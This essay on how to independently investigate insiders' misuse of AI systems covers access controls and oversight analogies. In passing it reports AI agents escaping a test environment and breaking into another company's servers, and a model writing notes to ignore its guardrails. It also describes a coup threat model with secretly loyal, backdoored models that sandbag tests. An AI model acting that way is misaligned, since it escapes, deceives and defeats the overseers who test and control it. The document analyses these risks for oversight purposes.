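# Independent investigation of AI misuse by the organisations that run the systems

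## Why an organisation is badly placed to investigate its own use of AI

An independent investigation of AI misuse is an inquiry into whether someone used an AI system for a wrongful purpose, conducted by investigators whom the organisation running the system does not choose, pay or direct. The familiar kind of misuse comes from customers, such as someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud. The company can see the request and has good reason to stop it. But the company's own staff also use its systems, often in stronger versions with fewer restrictions, and so do officials in government agencies. If one of them misuses a system, the employer keeps the records, pays the witnesses and may share the blame.

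The operator is the organisation that runs an AI system and controls access to it. (Some AI companies use "operator" to mean their business customers instead.) OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, are operators, and so are some state bodies. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has reached over 1.3 million users and that AI models now run on classified military networks. An insider is anyone with authorised access through employment, contract or office, including chief executives and senior officials as well as junior engineers.

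Privileged access means access beyond what ordinary users have. It can mean access to an unreleased model, other people's data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it), or system instructions (the standing text, supplied before a user types anything, that sets how a model should behave).

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, often before or without public release. Definitions differ on whether it includes models that are also publicly available. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives Meta's definition, which covers only models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes models that are also on sale, provided the company uses them for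 sensitive work such as AI research. The wider definition is safer for an investigator. Under Meta's, an executive who had the filters switched off on a publicly available model would not count as using it internally, even though no customer could do the same.

That leaves the helpful-only model, a version that its makers have trained to comply with requests, without the refusals built into the public version. If someone asks for a plan to stalk a person, the public version should decline, while a helpful-only version should produce the plan.

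### What an insider can reach

Customers reach a model through an app, or through an interface that lets their own software send it requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes that access as tiered, metered and logged, with refusal training and content filters on top. Inside the company, the same underlying model may have few of these restraints and far wider permissions. Employees may be able to rewrite its system instructions, connect it to other AI systems, let it read private code or let it start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an employee who could set the system instructions freely could tell the system always to act in that employee's own interest.

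Companies have ordinary reasons to use models with fewer safeguards internally. Safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, and the users are colleagues with contracts rather than anonymous strangers. Researchers also need unrestricted versions to find out the worst a model can do. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of its Mythos Preview model in a trial measuring how much it helps people with virology tasks. A helpful-only model on a company's servers is therefore no sign of wrongdoing, but it does mean that a malicious insider starts without the obstacle that stops most malicious customers.

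Stix and colleagues conceded in April 2025 that there was no public evidence about the permissions companies gave their internal systems, and they inferred much of their account from incentives. A year later, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) could cite Anthropic's own documentation for the helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview. The existence of such versions is therefore well documented, but what outsiders know about who may use them, and for what, still depends mostly on what each company chooses to disclose.

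Insiders also get the models earlier. Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months before releasing it. Some models may now never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that people at both companies were debating in November 2026 whether to stop releasing their strongest models and reserve them for internal deployment. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is hard to say how far the debate had gone. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models.

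A model used only inside an organisation also escapes most outside scrutiny. If a public chatbot does something objectionable, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors point it out. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment draws none of this attention, so information gets out only when the company discloses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for keeping outside authorities aware of internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds as a research priority, which suggests that nobody has a working version.

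### From victim to suspect

Insider misuse of AI takes three forms, depending on who is involved. An employee may break the rules alone, without anyone else knowing. A team or manager may act with tacit approval, where nobody senior gave an order but somebody senior knew or deliberately avoided finding out. Or the company's leadership, or the state body itself, may be behind the misuse.

When an employee acts alone, the operator is the victim of someone who broke its rules and abused its systems. It mostly wants the truth, though it may not want publicity. OpenAI presented itself this way in autumn 2026, when it linked a former engineer to an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. Cybernews' *OpenAI's spy device investigation faces expert skepticism* reports a warning from the security adviser Adam Pilton that the company might have destroyed fingerprints and DNA by mishandling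 the device. A lone insider can also be close to the investigators. Pistillo and colleagues list Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who had access to the bureau's counterintelligence data and shared such material with a hostile state.

When people in an organisation tacitly approve the misuse of AI, the organisation becomes both a witness and a suspect. A manager might keep receiving remarkably detailed briefings on a rival's staff without asking where they come from, or an administrator might grant a request for unrestricted access because the team is important. The employee who misused the system is still responsible, but the inquiry now has to find out who else knew. The people who would normally run it, in security, the legal department or line management, may have approved the access or seen the results themselves, which would give them an interest in a finding that blames only the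 employee.

When the suspected misuse is by the organisation's leadership or by a state body that runs the system, the operator is itself the suspect, and none of its employees outrank the people under suspicion. Stix and colleagues describe how this could arise without a conspiracy if a company restricts a powerful new model to a few executives, perhaps to the chief executive alone, and imposes strict non-disclosure agreements. Restricting access is a sensible defence against a rogue employee, but it also removes the colleagues who might have noticed an executive misusing the model.

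Existing security programmes do not help much with misuse that the organisation itself approves of, because they were designed to protect the organisation from its staff. Pistillo and colleagues quote the official US definition of insider risk, which is the danger that someone will use authorised access to harm "the security of the United States". A programme built on that definition looks for staff who harm their employer, so it has very little to detect when an official uses an AI system to harm a critic on the employer's behalf and with its approval.

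The organisation's level of involvement is also rarely clear at the start. A log entry may show an account, a time and a request, but these can be identical whether the user was acting on a private grudge or following a spoken instruction. An operator that treats every case as the work of a lone employee has decided the most important question before investigating it, and has chosen the one answer that makes it the victim. That answer will sometimes be correct, but outsiders have no good way to tell when.

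### Three conflicts of interest

The operator holds the evidence, sets the terms of any inquiry and stands to lose from an adverse finding. Any one of these is a reason to be cautious about a self-investigation, meaning an inquiry whose investigators the operator chooses, pays or directs.

The most practical reason is that the operator controls the evidence. The logs, the system instructions, the staff messages and the model itself are all on its machines, and even a cooperative operator may give access to only some of them. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, for six days on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,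 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that there was so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had agreed to admit the investigators, and no employee was accused of misuse. An operator seems unlikely to be more open when the suspect is one of its own executives.

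An organisation that investigates itself decides which accounts, weeks and people the inquiry covers, and how much of the result anyone else sees. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its own investigation had confirmed that three researchers mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company did not specify what the information was or how they had mishandled it. The finding may be sound, but nobody outside the company can check it. Statutes in California and New York leave developers similar room. They require large AI developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the regulators do not receive the underlying data and have no independent means of verifying the summaries. A summary of catastrophic risks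 would also probably not mention an employee who spied on one person.

An adverse finding loses the operator money, damages its reputation and perhaps leads to a lawsuit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list this among the obstacles to giving assessors access, since developers may fear that the assessors will uncover improprieties. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues make a serious counterargument in their paper on disclosure. They argue that finding a worrying use is ultimately in the developer's own interest, because the developer can then deal with the problem before it grows into an incident or an enforcement action.

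That reply works well for an employee acting alone, because the company loses little by exposing the employee and gains a good deal by removing them. It is weaker when managers tacitly approved the misuse, because the company would have to discipline people who may be valuable and who know sensitive information. It fails when the leadership is responsible, because in practice the leadership decides what "the developer's interest" is, and the people who would have to act on the finding are the people it would ruin. A board of directors with real independence could act against the leadership, and so could a regulator if it knew there was something to ask about.

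### What an internal inquiry does better

Internal inquiries are still useful, and in the first hours and days there is often no substitute for them. An operator's security team can suspend an account, copy the logs and interview the user in one afternoon, while an outsider would still be negotiating a confidentiality agreement. An operator would also struggle to meet some legal deadlines unless its own staff had already worked out roughly what happened. Kwon and Casper give the time limits for reporting a critical safety incident as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, shortened in both states to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

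Insiders also know the systems well enough to tell which tool writes which log, and whether a strange pattern of requests comes from a scheduled test or a person. The six days at OpenAI show how outsiders are hampered without this knowledge. But familiarity can also lead insiders to overlook problems. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

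Unlike an invited outsider, an employer can also order staff to answer questions, take away their access and dismiss them, as OpenAI's parting with the three researchers illustrates. These powers can also frighten witnesses when the questions concern senior managers. So the case for an internal inquiry is strongest when the operator is the victim, and in the early work of stopping the harm and securing the records, whoever is responsible.

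An invented case combines these difficulties. A senior executive at an AI company learns that a journalist is preparing an unflattering story about it. She uses an unreleased, helpful-only model, available to only a few dozen people, to compile files on his old articles, home address, relatives and debts, along with a ranked list of employees who might be his sources. The journalist has an account with the company's public chatbot, and the executive has access to customer records. A public version of the model would probably have refused, but this one finishes the work in eleven minutes. The head of security, who would normally investigate, reports to her. The session is logged on the company's servers under her account, but the log does not show whether she thought of it herself, whether her colleagues knew, or whether the chief executive had asked for it.

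## What insiders can do with a powerful AI system, and what is on record

The executive in that invented case wanted private information. Other insiders might use a system to change what it tells the public, to break into computers or, if AI becomes far stronger than it is today, to take power over a state. Each of these uses is more serious than the one before, and there are no documented cases of the last.

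### Private information

The company behind a popular chatbot stores conversations in which people describe their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. An employee with access could always have read a few, but with a model they could search millions for the handful that mention a particular politician. A model can also gather public material about someone, such as old posts, property records and relatives' photographs, into one file. This material is fairly harmless while it is scattered, but much less so once it is collected.

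Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a related point about governments. Many lack the staff to use their legal powers in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. The same probably applies to private grudges. Few executives would spend a week looking into a journalist's debts, or risk asking an assistant to do it, but the job is more tempting if it takes eleven minutes and involves nobody else.

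Clearview AI is the clearest real example of access by favour. The company sells a face search tool that matches a photograph of a stranger against a large collection of pictures, and in its early days investors and friends of the company could use it. People who worked there gave them access, presumably with the company's approval, which makes this kind of misuse hard to detect. A security team looking for stolen passwords or unauthorised log-ins would miss it, so someone would have to ask what each search was for.

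### Influence over what the public hears

Anyone who can edit a chatbot's system instructions can change its answers to every user at once, without retraining the model. In 2025 someone changed the system instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in ways that xAI called unauthorised. By that account, the company was the victim of somebody who broke its rules.

Davidson gave Filan a different account in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk. He said that Musk himself was "altering Grok's prompts to make it promote political views that he likes". He made the remark in passing, as an example of how leaders use their influence, and gave no evidence for it. He and xAI may also have been describing different changes. If xAI is right, an investigator should look for an employee who got round the approval process. If Davidson is right, the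 investigator should question Musk, who as the owner might not have broken any company rule by editing the prompts. xAI holds the history of who edited the instructions and on whose orders, which would do much to settle the matter.

Outsiders are more likely to notice this kind of misuse than any other, because the public sees the results. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of secret tampering with AI systems, treats political bias trained into a model as the least worrying form of tampering, because standard tests before release should reveal it. But those tests would not catch a change to the system instructions that was made after release and reversed the next morning. Users would also not easily notice a slight tilt in the answers to a few questions about one election.

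The effect of such a tilt depends on how persuasive the models are. Davidson, speaking from memory, told Filan about an experiment in which AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum scored close to the best human ones. Filan understood that the University of Zurich researchers would not publish it because it had broken the forum's rules. This is weak evidence that AI is highly persuasive, but it led Davidson to take persuasion more seriously.

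### Offensive cyber capability

A model that finds security flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker too. Anthropic used Mythos, its restricted model, to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Mozilla said that a preview of the model had helped it identify and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. An insider with the same model and worse intentions could look for a way into a rival company, a critic's email or their own employer's systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, also reports that Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

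Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it the same day. Bloomberg, which first reported the story on 21 April, said that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was. The guess drew on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training.

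According to Bloomberg, as relayed in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group had used Mythos regularly since launch day, though not for cybersecurity purposes. It still had access when the story appeared two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists documents, screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence, as well as a person familiar with the matter.

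Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". That wording suggests that the company learned of the problem from the reporters, although it may have noticed something earlier and not said so. The Next Web also reports Anthropic's statement that there was no evidence of any effect on its core systems, or of access beyond the vendor's environment. Only Anthropic and its vendor could check that, and the investigation was still under way when Anthropic said it.

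The contractor's employee counts as an insider because a contract gave them their access. Nobody has reported any harm from what the group did. The case mainly shows how widely "authorised access" can extend. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to the model, and that a leak was close to inevitable. To find out who had used Mythos on a given day, an investigator would need records from Anthropic, its vendors and perhaps dozens of customers.

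### Political and military power

The most an insider could gain is control of a country. In a military coup, officers seize the government by force. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one at a time, and Davidson gives Venezuela as an example. Forethought's paper argues that AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could let one person or a very small group carry out either kind of coup, even in an established democracy.

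Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson told Filan that American military personnel are "very, very opposed to breaking the law", which is a large part of why a president could not easily use them to stay in power.

AI could remove that obstacle if it replaced those people. In the paper's sense, an AI workforce is loyal to a leader when it follows that person's instructions above everything else. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI company trains systems to replace its senior engineers and to obey any legal instruction, because management thinks further ethical limits would slow the work down. In another, manufacturers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state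 without settling which comes first. Leaders have real authority and reasons to want obedient systems, and a war or other crisis would leave less time to argue about how obedient the systems should be.

If AI systems that were openly loyal to a leader met too much resistance, the leader could hide the loyalty. A system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users or the state while working for somebody else. The authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Today it would be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by many people. But a chief executive whose AI systems did the company's research could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation. That generation could then build it into its successors, and eventually into systems that the company supplied to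 the military.

The third part of the argument is exclusive access. The authors expect rising costs, and perhaps government plans to merge the leading projects, to reduce the number of companies at the frontier. The limits on a company's ordinary staff might not bind its chief executive, who could cite productivity, or a head of state, who could cite national security. The authors estimate that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, assuming each copy needs about as much computing as a human brain.

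These conditions reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI researchers can insert secret loyalties into other models, and someone with exclusive access to the best hacking and research tools can hide those loyalties from everyone else. A secretly loyal model can also deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate the capabilities available to the person it serves.

A coup could happen in several ways. A robot army could obey an illegal order or be secretly loyal to its developer. Somebody with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over the military's machines, or a company with automated factories could build its own weapons before the state reacted. A head of state could also seize power without robots, using a huge staff of AI strategists to win elections, target critics and dismantle courts. The plotters might not need most of the armed forces. Davidson relies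 on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a coup works once they all expect it to. Davidson thinks it could be enough if 10% of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Each of these steps is worrying for an investigator because it removes witnesses. Once management replaces an engineer with an obedient AI system, that engineer can no longer refuse an order, keep a copy of it or tell a regulator about it.

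### Objections to the coup argument

The authors accept that the AI of April 2025 could not do any of this, and more than a year later Banerjee and Aarne still judged that models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf. Cruder tampering already works, though. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of very different sizes. Tests for hidden loyalties are also weak so far. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that detection rates stayed low in experiments with deliberately tampered models.

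Banerjee and Aarne also list nation states first among the likely attackers and insiders second, whereas Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger. Some of the disagreement arises because the two papers address different questions. A foreign intelligence service has strong reasons to sabotage American government systems, but a chief executive, who can use the company's own staff and computers, has a much better chance of making a model personally loyal.

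Several of the better objections come from Davidson's conversation with Filan, and Davidson raises some of them himself. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model would risk being found out years later, if someone ran a new test on a stored copy. Records of the training data might also survive. Davidson accepts that this risk could deter a company until quite late, perhaps until its AI was good enough to plan the concealment.

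Filan suggested that the plotters might be afraid of their own model. If a company can train a model to hide its loyalty to the chief executive, the model might also be hiding goals of its own, and a coup would put it in charge. Davidson was not convinced, because the company would already have tested the model and judged it safe enough to sell. He added that training it to fool outside auditors on particular tests would not show that it could fool the company's own tests, which it had never seen. Filan answered that a coup would also mean pushing the model into the military faster than the company otherwise would, which would make relying on those tests riskier. Davidson called this a good point. But the risk would deter the people in charge only if they worried about hidden goals, and he doubts that they will worry enough.

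Davidson also pointed out that armed forces will use hundreds of specialised systems from different contractors, not identical robots running one model. One person would have to gain control of these systems while people looking for foreign spies reviewed the designs. He said this might be impossible. I think this is the strongest practical objection to the idea that a company could stage a coup, because it does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

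These difficulties are all smaller for a head of state, who can demand loyal systems in public. A president could argue that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief because soldiers do. Davidson thinks this would go against the clear purpose of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it. An investigator might then find that an official had taken a large step towards a coup without breaking the law.

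Critics can also say that safeguards are pointless against people who could switch them off. Forethought answers that some safeguards, such as contract terms between a company and a government, can be changed only if both sides agree, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second claim is plausible but hard to test. A government could also misuse the argument by claiming to fear a coup by AI companies as a reason to put its own allies in charge of them.

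Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law. Filan also questioned this remedy, pointing out that the United States began with an illegal act and that a state whose AI systems never break the law might become too hard to change. Davidson agreed that a naive version of the rule could lock in too much, and said he had not thought much about how often lawbreaking had done good.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". He supposed that a coup needs roughly two unlikely steps, each with a chance of about 40%, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because there is more than one route. The figure should be treated only as a summary of his worry.

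### How much the silence proves

There is no AI-enabled coup on public record, and there are very few smaller cases of insiders misusing AI. The accusations made against insiders in late 2026 have added little to that record. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three researchers who left OpenAI had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. If so, they broke the company's secrecy rules, but no one has said they used a model against anyone. The former engineer whom OpenAI linked to the hidden recorder is accused of using a microphone, not an AI system.

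OpenAI has also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. In one, according to CBS News, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal guardrails. Disclosures of this kind would probably miss a person who misused a model, because a helpful-only model that compiles a file on a journalist is behaving as its makers expect.

Whether a case becomes known also depends on what the insider wanted. People do not know about secret files kept on them. The victim of a hack may notice the break-in but is unlikely to trace it to somebody at an AI company. An official who expands surveillance under a valid law may have done nothing that colleagues feel able to report. Strange answers from a public chatbot are much harder to hide. The Mythos group became known because somebody showed a reporter what it was doing.

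The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that no insider has misused a company's models. If someone thinks it equally likely that an insider has misused them once or not at all, and that one such case in ten becomes public, then hearing of no case should lower their estimate of the probability of misuse only from 50% to about 47%. The absence of public cases is stronger evidence against frequent misuse. If there had been 20 separate cases, each with the same one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance that none had become public would be only about 12%. But the one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real one could be much lower. To estimate it, somebody with no stake in the result would have to search the operators' own records.

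## Deciding who may use the system, and for what

Investigators can identify misuse in an operator's records only if they know what each person was allowed to do. In the invented case, the log shows that an executive used a helpful-only model to compile files on a journalist. If the company had never decided who could use that model, or for what, the executive could say that she broke no rule, and she might be right. Clear rules about access can prevent some misuse, and they give investigators a standard to check the log against.

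### The parts of an access decision

The decision starts with the person's role. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities may need a helpful-only version, but a sales manager does not. Seniority is a poor guide, because an executive who decides what happens to a model rarely needs to use it without its safeguards. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers set separate criteria for sending requests to a model, fine-tuning it (further training that changes its behaviour) and accessing its weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. They also want developers to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access.

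The role covers a kind of work, and the stated purpose covers one task within it. The purpose should be specific enough for an investigator to check against the log, such as "Measure how often the model gives usable instructions for a cyberattack, using our standard test questions". "Research" is too broad because it rules nothing out. The purpose should also list any customer data the model will be able to read and any real people it will be asked about.

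The request then needs approval from someone who knows the work well enough to notice when a purpose does not fit a role, and who can refuse without suffering for it.

Access should also end on a set date unless somebody renews it, and the software has to enforce the date recorded on the form. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of surveillance powers by British public bodies. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes how MI5, Britain's domestic security service, discovered that it had failed to remove access to a hidden camera after the authorisation ended. MI5 reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures after its authorisation expired, or in which staff had been slow to cancel the authorisation.

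Emergencies need a faster route. If a flaw in a public model is doing harm at night, an engineer may need the unrestricted version before an approver is available. The usual solution is to let the engineer in, alert the approver automatically and review the access within a fixed time. British law treats urgent surveillance warrants in a similar way. A warrant can take effect without a judge's approval, but a judge must decide on it within three working days, and it lapses if the judge refuses. Officials can still get the procedure wrong. IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* mentions a Home Office error in signing out-of-hours warrants in 2021, which the department has since addressed. A dishonest insider would probably prefer the emergency route, so anyone who uses it often deserves a closer look.

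### Access tiers in a laboratory

Requiring a form for every chatbot question would make a laboratory unworkable. The table illustrates one way to match the level of approval to the danger. It does not describe any company's practice.

| Tier | What a malicious insider gains | Who has access | Approval | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Little that a customer lacks | All staff | Ordinary staff-use policy | When the person leaves |
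| Unreleased model | Stronger abilities, before anyone outside has defences | Staff whose work needs it | Manager and the team responsible for the model | After three months, unless renewed |
| Helpful-only model | Help that the public version would refuse | Named researchers and testers | Two people, one of them independent of the applicant | When the project ends |
| Weights and system instructions | A copy that works outside the company, or control over what every user hears | A few engineers | Two people for each copy or change, one of them independent of the applicant | When the task is done |

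The risk depends on the data as much as on the model. The first row understates the danger of an ordinary public model that can read customers' conversations, so access to those conversations should need its own permission.

Researchers may object that they run thousands of experiments on helpful-only models and cannot wait for approval each time. Britain's intelligence agencies have a similar problem with bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information mostly about people the agencies have no interest in. The agencies can apply for a class warrant, which covers datasets of one type, or a specific warrant, which covers a single dataset. Similarly, a laboratory could approve a programme of safety tests once and require separate approval for any work concerning a named living person.

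### The executive's request

Under these rules the executive would have had to submit something like this:

A senior executive might ask for an afternoon's use of an unreleased helpful-only model with access to customer records. The purpose would be to find a journalist's home address, relatives and debts, and to rank the employees who may be talking to the journalist. The head of security would decide whether to approve the request.

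Few people would put that in writing, and having to do so might have been enough to stop her. If it wasn't, she would have had to lie. She might have claimed to be testing whether the model could compile personal files from public sources, which is plausible because safety researchers do run such tests. But an alert approver would ask why an executive was running the test herself, and why it needed a real journalist and customer records. If the approver missed these problems, an investigator would later have a false statement in her name, and she could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules.

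The last line of the form is the weak point, because the head of security reports to her.

### A second approver and an independent one

Two-person approval requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. Delaney and colleagues include it among the safeguards that developers should describe to regulators. The requirement works well against an employee acting alone, who must recruit or deceive a colleague. It works less well when managers tacitly approve of the misuse, because both approvers may want to please the same manager.

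Independent authorisation requires an approver who does not answer to the person or body asking for approval. Who qualifies depends on who is asking. A manager in another department may be independent enough to approve an engineer's request, but an executive would need someone like a board member with no ties to her. If the company itself wants to do something questionable, the approver has to be someone the company cannot dismiss.

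In 2012 a Microsoft employee, Alex Kibkalo, leaked unreleased Windows software to a French blogger who used Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's investigators got permission from the company's legal compliance office, searched the blogger's mailbox and found messages from Kibkalo. The search became public in March 2014, when American prosecutors charged him.

Microsoft could say that it had a serious reason to search a customer's private mail, that its terms of service allowed the search and that its lawyers had approved it. But those lawyers worked for the company, which was also the victim of the leak. John Frank, its deputy general counsel, pointed out that courts do not issue orders for a company to search itself, because it needs none. He promised that in future Microsoft would search only if the evidence would have justified a court order. A legal team separate from the investigators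 would judge that first, then an outside lawyer who had been a federal judge.

The former judge would have been more detached than the compliance office, but Microsoft would still have chosen and paid him or her. About a week later the company's general counsel, Brad Smith, went further, saying that Microsoft would no longer inspect customers' private content itself when it suspected them of trafficking in property stolen from the company. It would refer the matter to law enforcement, which would normally need a warrant from a judge with no connection to Microsoft.

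The blogger was in a similar position to the journalist in the invented case, who has an account with the chatbot company he is writing about. A rule like Smith's would have barred the executive from reading his conversations, even if she sincerely believed that one of his sources had stolen documents. But the rule would still have been a company policy, which the company's leaders could change.

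### What British judges refuse

British law requires independent approval for the most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister (or a chief officer, for some police warrants) can no longer authorise it alone. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must also approve the warrant, an arrangement officials call the double lock.

The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, including eight of the 3,036 to hack into devices and one of the 3,059 to intercept communications. There were about 7,200 applications across all the categories in which IPCO records a commissioner's decision, so the refusal rate was just under 0.2%. Refusals were also rare in 2023 and earlier years, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

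The refusal rate could mean that the commissioners approve applications without proper scrutiny, or that officials do not submit bad applications when they know a judge will read them. The commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases in 2024, and approved most of those once the applicants had explained or revised them, so they do at least read the applications. But the figures do not show how many of the approved warrants a second, equally independent judge would have refused.

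The reasons for a refusal can be more informative than the refusal rate. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, who reviews certain activities that ministers have authorised for the country's intelligence agencies, received 14 authorisations in 2025. He approved 13 in full and one in part. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026) explains that in the partly approved case, the minister wanted to allow a new class of otherwise unlawful acts. The minister had not explained how some of them would stay within the statute, or addressed their possible effect on institutions such as universities and the free press. An AI company could publish reasons at this level of detail without revealing secrets.

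British error figures need similar care. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. IPCO classed none of them as serious, a category that requires significant harm to someone. Most of the increase came from MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, which rose from 43 to 113. IPCO attributes that rise to stricter audits of the reasons staff gave for examining the data, which mostly found typing mistakes. A laboratory that starts checking its access forms should therefore expect its error count to rise, and a regulator should not punish it for that.

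The agencies find and report most of these errors themselves. This may work well for typing mistakes, but someone who deliberately lies about a search has good reason to make the form look correct. IPCO also carries out inspections (393 in 2024), which have a better chance of catching such a person.

The British system has weaknesses of its own. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants that the commissioners review, also sets IPCO's budget, and cut it by about 4% for 2025/26. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let the commissioner see certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner got them in September 2024, after a new Foreign Secretary took office and the commissioner made a formal request under his powers to compel disclosure. An approver appointed by an AI company would usually have no such powers.

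Approval also does little to control what happens to the material afterwards. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has lost track of thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other devices. Some may hold data obtained under the 2016 Act. The watchdog does not allege that any of them reached an adversary. Model weights pose the same problem, since deciding carefully who may use a model does little good once somebody has an untracked copy.

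### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI reformed its searches of data collected under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act without involving a judge. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Many of these foreigners talk to Americans, whose messages end up in the same database. FBI staff could search it using an American's name, email address or phone number if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

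They often broke that rule. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, described many improper searches in an opinion released in May 2023. One analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify a search. FBI staff had also searched for 133 people arrested around the time of the summer 2020 protests.

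These analysts had security clearances, authorised accounts and usually some connection to a real investigation. Their role entitled them to use the database, but they ran some searches for improper purposes, and nobody checked the purpose of those searches in advance.

From 2021 FBI staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, whereas the system had previously included it by default. They needed a lawyer's approval to run 100 or more searches as a batch, a rule that would have covered the search for the donors. They also had to write a reason specific to the case before reading any results of a search for an American. Searches involving politicians, journalists or religious groups needed approval from more senior staff. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, with an exception for threats to life.

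The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes the number of searches each year. It reported up to 3.4 million in the year to November 2021, of which about 1.9 million came from a single investigation into foreign hackers. The following year's total was about 204,000, or about 119,000 under a new method that counts repeated searches for the same term only once. By that method, the count fell to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* (Collins, 2026) reports a slight rise in 2025, still well below the earlier levels.

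The fall is still very large without the hacking investigation and the change in counting, and it happened while the approvers were still FBI employees. Changing a default setting and asking for a written reason seem to have prevented many careless searches. An AI company could easily do both, for instance by disconnecting its internal models from customer data unless an employee asks for the connection and explains why.

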